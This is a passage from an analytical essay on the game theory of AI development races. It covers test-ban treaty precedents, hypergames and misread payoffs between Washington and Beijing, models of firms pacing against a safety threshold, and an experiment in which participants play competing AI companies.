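The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only if 44 named states ratify it. If each had been 95% likely to ratify, independently of the rest, the chance that all would do so would have been about 10%. For an even chance, each would have had to be 98.4% likely to ratify. The real prospects were worse, because India had already said that it wouldn't sign and the negotiators named it anyway. The United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew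 its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. At the end of 2024, nine of the 44 had either not ratified or withdrawn their ratification, and the treaty was not in force.

On the same assumptions, a requirement that any 40 of the 44 countries ratify would have had a 93% chance of being met. But 40 ratifications would have reassured nobody if the missing four were the United States, Russia, China and India. A threshold based on the number of countries works only if they are roughly interchangeable, and in nuclear weapons and AI they aren't.

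The larger powers did not resume nuclear testing after the entry condition failed. They kept to their self-declared moratoriums, and only North Korea tested from 1999 to the end of 2024. An international network of sensors, built in preparation for the treaty, could already detect tests. Mutual restraint survived as an equilibrium without the treaty's legal force, probably because the larger powers had already tested enough to gain little from starting again, which is not yet true of the leaders in AI.

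The earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty took the opposite approach. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which signed it in 1963. It took effect about two months after they signed, and more than a hundred other countries joined later. France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the founders didn't resume atmospheric testing. They were far enough ahead that the outsiders' tests didn't threaten them, and they could still test underground.

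A club of leading AI developers could begin in the same way, with two or three members and a limit that requires them to give up little, and then admit others. Weber's experiment suggests admitting newcomers slowly and letting them see the club's full record of compliance. The founders of the 1963 treaty had time to wait for others to join. If the companies trailing the leading AI developers are only a year or two from matching their capabilities, a club that grows slowly may not admit them before they catch up.

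## Rivals who misread each other's payoffs

Whether a government joins an agreement on AI depends on what it thinks the other members want, and it may be mistaken. The models of uncertainty described earlier don't cover every such mistake. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a country doesn't know its rival's costs, but it knows the correct probability of each possible cost. A government that is wrongly certain its rival is out to win is in a worse position, because it assigns zero probability to the truth.

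### Different pictures of the game

Peter Bennett introduced the hypergame in 1977 to describe players who each act on their own picture of the game. These pictures can differ on who is playing, what each player can do and which outcomes each prefers (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, 2025).

Bennett's best-known case is the fall of France in 1940. According to *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025), the French high command thought it was choosing between reinforcing the Maginot Line and reinforcing the north. The main German attack came through the Ardennes, between the two. The French may have chosen sensibly in the game they thought they were playing, but that game did not include an attack there.

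In a game of incomplete information, players know what they are unsure of and assign a probability to each possibility. In the simplest kind of hypergame, each player assumes that everyone sees the game as it does, so it assigns no such probabilities. Hypergames also usually need only the order of each player's preferences, so an analyst can use them without guessing how much better one outcome is than another.

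### Two governments that both want to stop

Suppose A and B both have assurance payoffs, with R = 10, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Each would hold back if it were at least 17% sure that the other would. But each believes that the other has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the running example, with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. The table shows the game as A sees it. The first number in each cell is A's own payoff, and the second is the payoff A believes B would get.

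| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A concludes that B will race no matter what A does, so A races to get 1 instead of 0. B reasons the same way about A. Each ends up with 1, although each could have had 10.

A correctly predicted that B would race, but wrongly believed that B would race even if B trusted A. Nothing that happens will reveal this error. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call an outcome stable if it is an equilibrium of the game as each player perceives it. No player is then surprised, so none has a reason to reconsider its beliefs. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) makes the same point.

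Other mistakes correct themselves. In one of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together but must choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He wrongly thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly thinks he has no interest in music. So he goes to the concert and she goes to the boxing match, which gives them both an obvious reason to talk.

In another of their examples, the underlying game is an assurance game, but one player wrongly believes that the other will choose the uncooperative option whatever happens. The other player is better informed and sees both equilibria. The only stable outcome is still the worse equilibrium, so one side's misreading is enough to sustain a race. If the better-informed player happens to cooperate, both players are surprised, which could lead them to start correcting the mistake.

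### Why racing looks like proof

Governments often treat a rival's arming as evidence of hostility. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a peaceful rival would have been to arm in the same circumstances. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be peaceful or determined to win, and is sure that B would race if determined to win.

| A's estimate of the chance that a peaceful B would race anyway | A's belief that B is determined to win, after one year of racing | After five years |
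|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 97% |
| 90% | 53% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

(The last column treats each year's racing as separate evidence.)

In the example, a peaceful B would certainly race because it fears A, so A should learn nothing from five years of racing about whether B is peaceful. A leader who knows that his own country is no threat can easily miss this, because he assumes that B knows it too and that a peaceful B would therefore have stopped. That assumption puts him in the top row.

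In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis warns that leaders' perceptions often differ from reality and from each other's, and that deterrence is likely to misfire if leaders don't understand how the other side sees the world. If A mistakes a frightened B for an aggressor and speeds up its AI programme to deter B, then B will take the extra speed as further evidence that A is a threat.

Better intelligence on one side wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose A discovers that B is peaceful and races only because it misreads A's payoffs. Trencsenyi and colleagues call this a second-level hypergame, in which at least one player knows that the players may see the game differently. A still races because it expects B to race, but it now knows that it must change B's beliefs, since B's aims are already peaceful. Even if both governments learned each other's true payoffs, each might think the other still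 saw it as an aggressor, and both would keep racing.

### When trust is the mistake

Now suppose A still has assurance payoffs and wrongly believes that B does too, when B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A sees two equilibria, expects B to prefer the better one as A does, and holds back. B races, so A gets 0 and B gets 5.

If A trusts B by mistake, the error doesn't last, because A sees at once that B has done something it didn't expect. Mistaken distrust leads B to behave as A feared, so over a long rivalry more errors of distrust should survive than errors of trust. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner lasting control, there is no next round, and A finds out about B too late to use the information.

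With these payoffs, trusting the wrong rival lowers A's payoff by just 1, the difference between P and S, while mutual distrust lowers it by 9. Many supporters of racing would put S far lower. If S were −50, A would have to be 91% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself, and a small chance of misplaced trust would outweigh a large chance of needless racing. Both mistakes are dangerous, since overestimating and underestimating a rival's hostility have each led to wars.

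B also has a reason to encourage A's mistake. Hitler's 1935 promise to limit his fleet encouraged the same kind of mistake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play American and Chinese leaders and AI companies. Even after players agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. Real governments may be more careful or more ruthless than people playing a game about rivalry.

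### The Bayesian reply

Some theorists would object that hypergames add nothing new. The standard tool for incomplete information is the Bayesian game, which Harsanyi developed in the 1960s. Each player may be one of several "types", each with its own payoffs and beliefs about the other players' types. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, prove that any simple hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game.

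In the example of mutual distrust, A has two possible types. One is the real A, which has assurance payoffs and is certain that B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The other is the A that B imagines, which has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. B has two corresponding types. Both governments race in the rewritten game, as they do in the hypergame.

The players in the rewritten game have no shared prior, that is, no common set of starting odds that they adjust only because they learn different things. If A and B had one, A's certainty that B wants to win would mean that the shared odds gave no chance to two peaceful governments meeting, even though both governments are peaceful.

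The difference affects how often needless races should occur. Suppose governments are either peaceful, with assurance payoffs, or in a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone knows the true proportions. A peaceful government with a critical belief of one in six is forced to race only if fewer than one in six of its possible rivals are peaceful. In that case, two peaceful governments meet less than 3% of the time if governments' motives are independent. If motives are correlated, the figure can be higher, but it stays below about 9%.

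Two peaceful governments could race even without misjudging each other, because mutual racing is always an equilibrium in this game. Fear can also spread when many governments fall between peaceful and aggressive, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But if few governments were of an intermediate type, and doubts about each other's motives still often forced peaceful rivals to race, the most likely explanation would be that they had misjudged each other.

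Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, notes that a hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game only if players are aware of every relevant possibility. A Bayesian version of the fall of France would have the French high command consider an attack through the Ardennes and judge it ruinous for Germany, even if the attack never occurred to them. The difference between overlooking an attack and dismissing it matters little when predicting a single choice, but it matters more for what players do afterwards, because a player who has just seen something it never thought of may revise its whole view of the game.

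AI policy may have blind spots of this kind. A government that has planned only for a rival that races or holds back may overlook one that lets others race and steals the result. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' sessions, theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events.

For most other purposes, the Bayesian version is more realistic, because governments are rarely certain about their rivals. In this version, A races out of distrust if it is more than 83% sure that B will race, and a larger cooperative payoff (R) would raise that threshold. But if A is certain that B will race, no increase in A's own R will change its choice.

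An improved agreement can still help when a government is certain about its rival's payoffs, because better terms raise its estimate of what the rival gains from restraint. If new terms add 3 to what each side gets from mutual restraint, A's estimate of B's R rises from 3 to 6, which is above B's T of 5. A now thinks B has assurance-game payoffs. A's estimate is still too low, since B's true R is 13, but A no longer has to race because of the error. This works only if A believes that B values the added benefits. A government that thinks its rival mainly wants supremacy will not believe that medicines and economic growth could change the rival's mind.

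### The nuclear arms race as a perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous studied whether the Cold War superpowers had misread each other's payoffs. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he used surveys of the United States Senate and of a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with the two countries' public declarations. He concluded that the arms race was probably a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see the payoffs differently and neither sees them correctly.

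Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives a more exact definition. Each side ranks mutual arms reductions (R) highest and disarming while the other arms (S) lowest, but thinks the other side ranks arming alone (T) highest.

The definition is slightly broader than the example of A and B, because T is also the highest payoff in Chicken and deadlock. If A thought B had deadlock payoffs, A would race, as before. If A thought B had Chicken payoffs, A's reasoning would be circular. A would expect B to back down if A raced, and would then prefer to hold back too. But if A held back, it would expect B to race, which would make A want to race again.

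By 1993, Plous thought that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War but had since changed. If so, the distrust was justified at first and later became mistaken. A government can therefore misread its rival by keeping a view that used to be accurate.

The evidence about preferences is weaker than the definition of a perceptual dilemma. For the 1993 article, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what the Soviet and American leaders wanted. Their answers show how informed outsiders saw the superpowers, but outsiders can share a misperception or invent a reassuring one. Senators who tell a researcher that they would most like both sides to disarm may be giving the respectable answer, and people standing in for Soviet leaders may not think like them. In a separate survey of Australian federal parliamentarians,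 a chamber of commerce, army members and peace groups, respondents described the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma more often than as a perceptual dilemma.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), a follow-up experiment with the same title, gives Plous's distinction firmer support. Subjects played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma, against a strategy that either simply matched their choices or cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched them. Matching alone sustained competitive behavior, attitudes and emotions in both games. Starting with unconditional cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Two sides that only respond in kind could therefore look the same whether or not they have misread each other.

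Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, also consider the possibility that each superpower was acting mainly out of fear. They argue that many bad decisions come from asking the wrong question, even when the analysis is competent. An expert who is asked how to stay ahead of an aggressive rival may answer well without ever checking whether the rival is aggressive.

### How Washington and Beijing describe the AI race

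American and Chinese officials describe the competition over AI in different terms. Days after Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In August 2025, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

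In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence that China is racing the United States to build AGI is weak, and that repeating the story of such a race is itself dangerous. If he is right, Washington and Beijing are in a hypergame in which each side sees different choices, with American leaders seeing a race to superintelligence and Chinese leaders seeing a contest to put useful AI to work.

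A country that misreads its rival's payoffs can provoke the behaviour it expects. Suppose China has the assurance payoffs and is not trying to build superintelligence, but the United States believes otherwise and races. China then gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races. American officials would have correctly predicted that China would race, but been wrong about why.

The two governments also gave different accounts of the AI talks they agreed to hold in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and said both sides had agreed on the term (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Reuters, September 2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but a day later it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

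Beijing might have avoided the American name because it doesn't think it is competing for superintelligence. It might equally be competing and prefer not to say so, or its diplomats might have disliked using the other side's phrase. The wording fits all three explanations. The agreement to talk is more useful because it gives each side a chance to ask what the other means.

### Evidence that the rivalry is real

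China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Alibaba's road map goes further and aims at superintelligence. A plan to spread AI through the economy also pays for chips, data centres and engineers that a race to superintelligence would need, so China could adopt such a plan with either aim. A proposal for international cooperation is also compatible with either aim, because a government hoping to slow its rival down would make one too.

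The government may not share the companies' aims. Alibaba's chief executive might want superintelligence while officials in Beijing want reliable software for factories. But officials could adopt the company's aim later. In Aschenbrenner's view, a Chinese government that isn't racing in 2026 may just be unconvinced that superintelligence is coming, and its payoffs could change as AI improves, much as Plous thought the superpowers' preferences had changed.

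China's leaders also have good evidence that Washington wants to win. American officials say so, and since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. If the American government would rather win than share a safe agreement, its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and China reads them correctly. Only the United States could then be misreading its rival, and correcting that mistake wouldn't end the race, because the United States would race even against a rival it trusted.

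### Evidence that could settle the question

A government needs to look at choices that a frightened rival and an ambitious one would make differently to tell them apart. If B expects A to race, B will race whether it is frightened or ambitious. If B has good reason to think that A will hold back, a frightened B, which has assurance payoffs, will stop, while an ambitious B, which has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, will keep racing.

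Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is peaceful. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented for illustration.

| What A sees | Chance if B is peaceful | Chance if B wants to win | A's belief that B is peaceful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B says it wants mutual restraint | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| B races while A races | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| B matches a pause that A has begun | 60% | 10% | 40% |
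| B ignores the pause | 40% | 90% | 5% |

B's cooperative statements barely change A's belief because, as Aumann argued, both kinds of B would make them. Aggressive statements are only a little more informative. A politician may talk about winning to please voters, and a company may do so to get subsidies or avoid regulation, so some of those who talk this way would accept a good agreement.

A matched pause can raise A's belief that B is peaceful from 10% to 40%. That is more than the 17% A needs at R = 10, as long as a peaceful B would reliably keep its side of the agreement. An ignored pause doesn't prove that B isn't peaceful, because a frightened B might suspect a trick. If B ignored one pause and matched the next, A's belief would still rise to 23%, which is a reason to try more than once. Plous recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives.

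A rival's budgets, internal orders and division of computing power between safety work and faster training are better evidence of its intentions than speeches, because they are harder to stage for a foreign audience. Racing is also better evidence of ambition when the country doing it has a comfortable lead, since a country that trails may race only because it fears being dominated. Beijing can therefore learn more from what the United States does with its lead than Washington can learn from China's attempts to catch up, unless the American lead is so short that fear explains the racing on both sides.

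## Races that unfold over time

In most of the games described so far, each side chooses only once. A side that races against a restrained rival gets T, the full reward of an uncontested lead. But AI developers can often see a rival speeding up and respond by speeding up too, so a lone racer may not keep its advantage for long. A side that slows down can also speed up again if nobody follows it. These possibilities change which outcomes are stable, even if the payoffs stay the same.

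### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed, slower than racing. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster strikes, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with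 its rival's.

In symbols:

- g is the speed of the safety threshold, between 0 and 1.
- D is the leading firm's capability minus the threshold.
- λ (lambda) is the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. It is zero when D is zero or less and positive when D is above zero, and it may rise with D.
- A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Both α and β are positive, and α is larger, so both firms earn more if they advance together.
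- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.

The firms restrain themselves by pacing, which means moving together along the threshold at speed g.

For a worked case, let α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, and let the hazard be constant above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year but a disaster may end them. If both pace, profits grow by about 5% a year in safety. A stream of profit that grows at rate x and faces hazard λ is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ − x) times its starting level. This gives the four payoffs, in years' worth of starting profit, for two firms that start level on the threshold and fix their speeds for good. (Fudenberg and Koh use R for racing and P for pacing. Here the letters keep their earlier meanings.)

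| Hazard above the threshold | T | R | P | S | If speeds are fixed for good | If firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.1 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Assurance game | Pacing only |

The last column shows Fudenberg and Koh's main result, which concerns Markov perfect equilibria. In these equilibria, each firm's plan depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and is its best reply from every position the firms could reach. They compare always racing with pacing. With a constant hazard, only racing is an equilibrium when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)α. Both are equilibria between these cutoffs, which are 5% and 15% in the worked case.

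Each cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing from full speed to the threshold's speed. If both firms slow down, each loses (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so both equilibria exist only because each firm's progress lowers the other's profits.

### Why the ability to respond matters

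At a hazard of 2%, each firm prefers mutual racing to mutual pacing. Either firm can secure at least the mutual-racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so mutual pacing cannot last.

At 10%, the fixed-speed payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, so pacing would not be an equilibrium if the firms chose only once. It is an equilibrium when they can respond to each other over time. A firm that speeds up never collects T, 6.7, because its rival starts racing as soon as it falls behind. The firm gets about 4.0 from mutual racing, less than the 5.0 it would get from pacing. Racing is also an equilibrium, since a firm that slows down against a rival that always races loses profit. The firms therefore face the problem of an assurance game.

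At 20%, the fixed-speed payoffs are those of an assurance game, in which mutual racing is normally an equilibrium. The game has not become a harmony game, because if the firms are level and one is certain to race forever, the other gets 2.9 by racing and 2.0 by pacing. Slowing down alone doesn't make that firm any safer, because its rival's capability determines the danger.

Always racing fails as a plan at a 20% hazard because a firm with a lead would not want to follow it. The leader's own capability sets the danger, so the leader can avoid the hazard by slowing to the threshold's speed and giving up 15 points of growth, even if its rival never slows. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules out plans that a firm would abandon in this way. If each firm's plan had to be optimal only along the path actually taken, mutual racing from a level start would remain an equilibrium at any hazard. "Pacing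 only" means that pacing is a Markov perfect equilibrium and always racing is not. Fudenberg and Koh do not rule out other equilibria.

### What the leader and the follower do

Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level. The leader may race to some distance above the threshold, then pause until its rival or the threshold catches up. If waiting would reduce its payoff too much, it keeps racing. When the firms are level, they race while below the threshold and pace once they reach it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they keep racing.

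In the worked case, with a hazard of 10%, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about one and a half years of full-speed work. The rival gains half a unit a year while the leader paces, so closing a lead of that size takes about three years. With a larger lead, the leader does better by racing forever, and the rival cannot stop it. With a hazard of 20%, a leader on the threshold waits no matter how large its lead is.

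Firms above the threshold are in a harder position because pausing does not remove the danger from systems they have already built. At a hazard of 10%, two firms at the same level pause only if the threshold will reach them within about 1.8 years. At 20%, they will wait up to about 3.3 years. A call for pacing may therefore come too late, even if the firms would have accepted it earlier.

Whether the leader paces also depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again. Against a rival that always races, this is worth 0.340 per unit of the firm's starting profit, compared with 0.345 from racing immediately, because the firm gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.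 Slowing down would be worthwhile if both firms paced after the rival caught up.

Firms that remember past conduct can also use a grim trigger, in which both pace until either departs from pacing, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the trigger sustains pacing exactly when mutual pacing gives the firms at least as high a payoff as mutual racing. Mutual pacing is not always the best agreement for the firms, even when it is the safest. When the hazard is constant and between the two cutoffs, and α exceeds r + λ, both firms can gain more by taking turns at risky development above the threshold.

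### Why faster safety progress may not stop a race

When safety progresses faster, a firm that slows down to keep to the threshold gives up less growth. In the worked case, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3%. At a hazard of 10%, always racing would then no longer be an equilibrium.

This depends on the danger jumping to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to D, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. The growth a firm gives up by pacing and the danger it avoids both shrink as g approaches 1.

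With the same α, β and r, and g at 0.5, always racing is an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 12 percentage points for each unit of capability above the threshold. As g approaches 1, that limit falls to about 4.5 points. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the limit stays above zero, so racing can still be an equilibrium when safety research moves almost as fast as capability. Faster safety research makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases, but the firms must still expect each other to pace.

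Making the technology itself safer can make a disaster more likely. In the worked case, lowering the hazard above the threshold from 20% to 10% makes racing an equilibrium again. If the firms had been pacing and switched to racing, the chance of a disaster over five years would rise from zero to 39%.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a similar effect between states. In their model, each state sees how much the other knows about a new technology. In every period, a state can deploy a powerful but poorly understood version, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait and perhaps learn more. The first to deploy successfully wins. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without danger.

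In one example from Stafford and colleagues, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster and one state leads the other. Both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader can wait too. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, though large enough improvements would make it safer. Stafford and colleagues look only at the safest equilibrium in each case, and note that in a middle range states hold back only if they expect each other to.

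### Progress that a rival cannot see

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, firms can see each other's capability at every moment. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. An extension of the model assumes that each new system stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, and affects profits and danger only when the firm deploys it. The assumption about danger is optimistic, because an AI system could escape its makers' control before its release.

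A firm that starts racing in secret can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but the cheat keeps its lead. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating works out as

T − (T − P) × e^(−L ÷ T).

A firm that cheats gets P if its rival responds without any lag. If the lag is very long, the firm gets almost T, as in the game where each firm chooses only once. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last in the worked case.

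| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing impossible at any lag |
| 6% | 6 months |
| 8% | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 3.1 years |
| 12% | 5.3 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium at every hazard and every lag, so shortening the lag makes pacing possible without making it certain.

These lags would be shorter if AI progress sped up. If α, β, r and the hazard were all five times as large, the 3.1-year lag would shrink to about seven and a half months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. If a company hid its models for six months, that would be a third of this period.

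Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work. A company could gain from allowing inspection even if it never planned to cheat, because its rival would have less reason to suspect it.

### How fast news travels between rivals

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a simpler version of this problem. Each of two firms races until it stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

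If both firms are known to be rational, slow news is enough to sustain a race. Let profits have the same form as before, with a constant hazard above α. Racing forever is an equilibrium when news arrives at a rate below

rα ÷ (λ − α + β).

In their example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, so a race lasts one period on average before disaster. The critical rate is 1/15, so racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would still like the other to stop first, so they may hold out for a while.

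A firm may also suspect that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. It then has two ways to stop at an acceptable risk. Both firms can stop together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. The table uses the same example to show how confident a firm must be that its rival is rational for each way to work.

| Average delay before news arrives | Needed to stop together | Needed to stop first |
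|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 7% | 30% |
| 2 periods | 9% | 17% |
| 1 period | 12% | 11% |
| Half a period | 18% | 8% |

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will also follow sooner. It makes stopping together harder, because each firm is tempted to keep racing at the agreed time and stop only after confirming that its rival has. If each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when the news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore lead to a disaster that a larger improvement would prevent.

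The required trust is low because racing in this example is so dangerous that it is worth little. The pattern matters more than the percentages, but it depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the threat of restarting can support either an early stop or a longer race.

Their conclusion about dangerous technology also changes if the danger outlasts the race. When stopping ends the danger, a higher hazard always shortens the race. If the danger remains after everyone stops, a firm that stops avoids only the further increase in danger, and it has less to lose from that increase when the hazard is already high. With a discount rate of 10%, adding one percentage point to a 1% yearly hazard lowers a firm's future value by about 8%, while adding it to a 20% hazard lowers it by about 3%.

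### What rivals learn about who is ahead

Monitoring shows whether a rival has slowed down, but it may also show how far the rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous. They extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team trades safety for performance, by letting luck affect who wins. Luck matters less as the race's decisiveness, m, rises. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% when m is 10.

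States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. Public knowledge of the states' positions is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads decide the race, because the extra corner-cutting then outweighs the reduced competition between states that are far apart.

Secrecy can also lead a state to race against a rival that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein, who had urged Franklin Roosevelt to take nuclear weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. An AI inspectorate could try to combine the benefits of secrecy and openness by reporting whether each side is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing its exact capabilities. This would be hard if the agreed limit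 were a level of capability.

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are tied. A laggard deploys a poorly understood system when it badly fears losing and has a fair chance of winning with what it has. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. When the laggard has little fear of losing, or is too far behind to win, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

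Export controls on AI chips could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. A rival left with no realistic chance may give up, but if the controls leave the rival close enough to gamble, it may cut corners it would not cut in an even race. Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap. They suggest that reducing enmity may be the better policy, since greater enmity never lowers the danger in their model.

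### More rivals, other motives and safety work that responds

Fudenberg and Koh prove their pacing result for two firms. Their argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will stop if they can see each other perfectly extends to larger groups, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it. But each firm must trust that everyone still racing will respond rationally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that adding laboratories raises the threshold at which racing becomes worthwhile for each one. Each may put a smaller share of its resources into research, but the total danger still rises in the paper's calibrated cases. In its model, a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. If all of them published their capability findings at once, none could gain a lead by racing, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen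 together.

The firms in the pacing model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Governments might be harder to restrain than these firms. In the model, falling behind lowers a firm's profit gradually and the race has no finish line, so a firm that has been cheated can still race and earn something. A government that expects the first superintelligence to decide the race permanently would not expect a second chance, so its choice would be closer to the single choice in the basic game.

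The model fixes the speed of safety progress, g, but in practice companies help determine it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that computing power spent on safety is not available for serving customers or advancing capability, and treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain. A laboratory that moves computing power to safety work raises g but slows itself, while its rivals share the benefit without giving up any computing power. Each laboratory therefore has an incentive to leave the work to the others, and the pacing model omits this incentive. Faster AI progress could also speed up safety research, since AI systems can do some of that research. In that case, pacing would slow the threshold too, and firms would give up more growth by pacing than the model assumes.

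## What people and AI models do in simulated races

In the pacing model, a firm that falls behind races until it draws level, and each firm speeds up if its rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave this way. They recruited participants online and paired them to play two companies competing over a new technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

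In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe (restraint) or Unsafe (racing). Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. After each round, both players saw what the other had chosen and how far each company had moved.

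Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds and nobody knew when theirs would end. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

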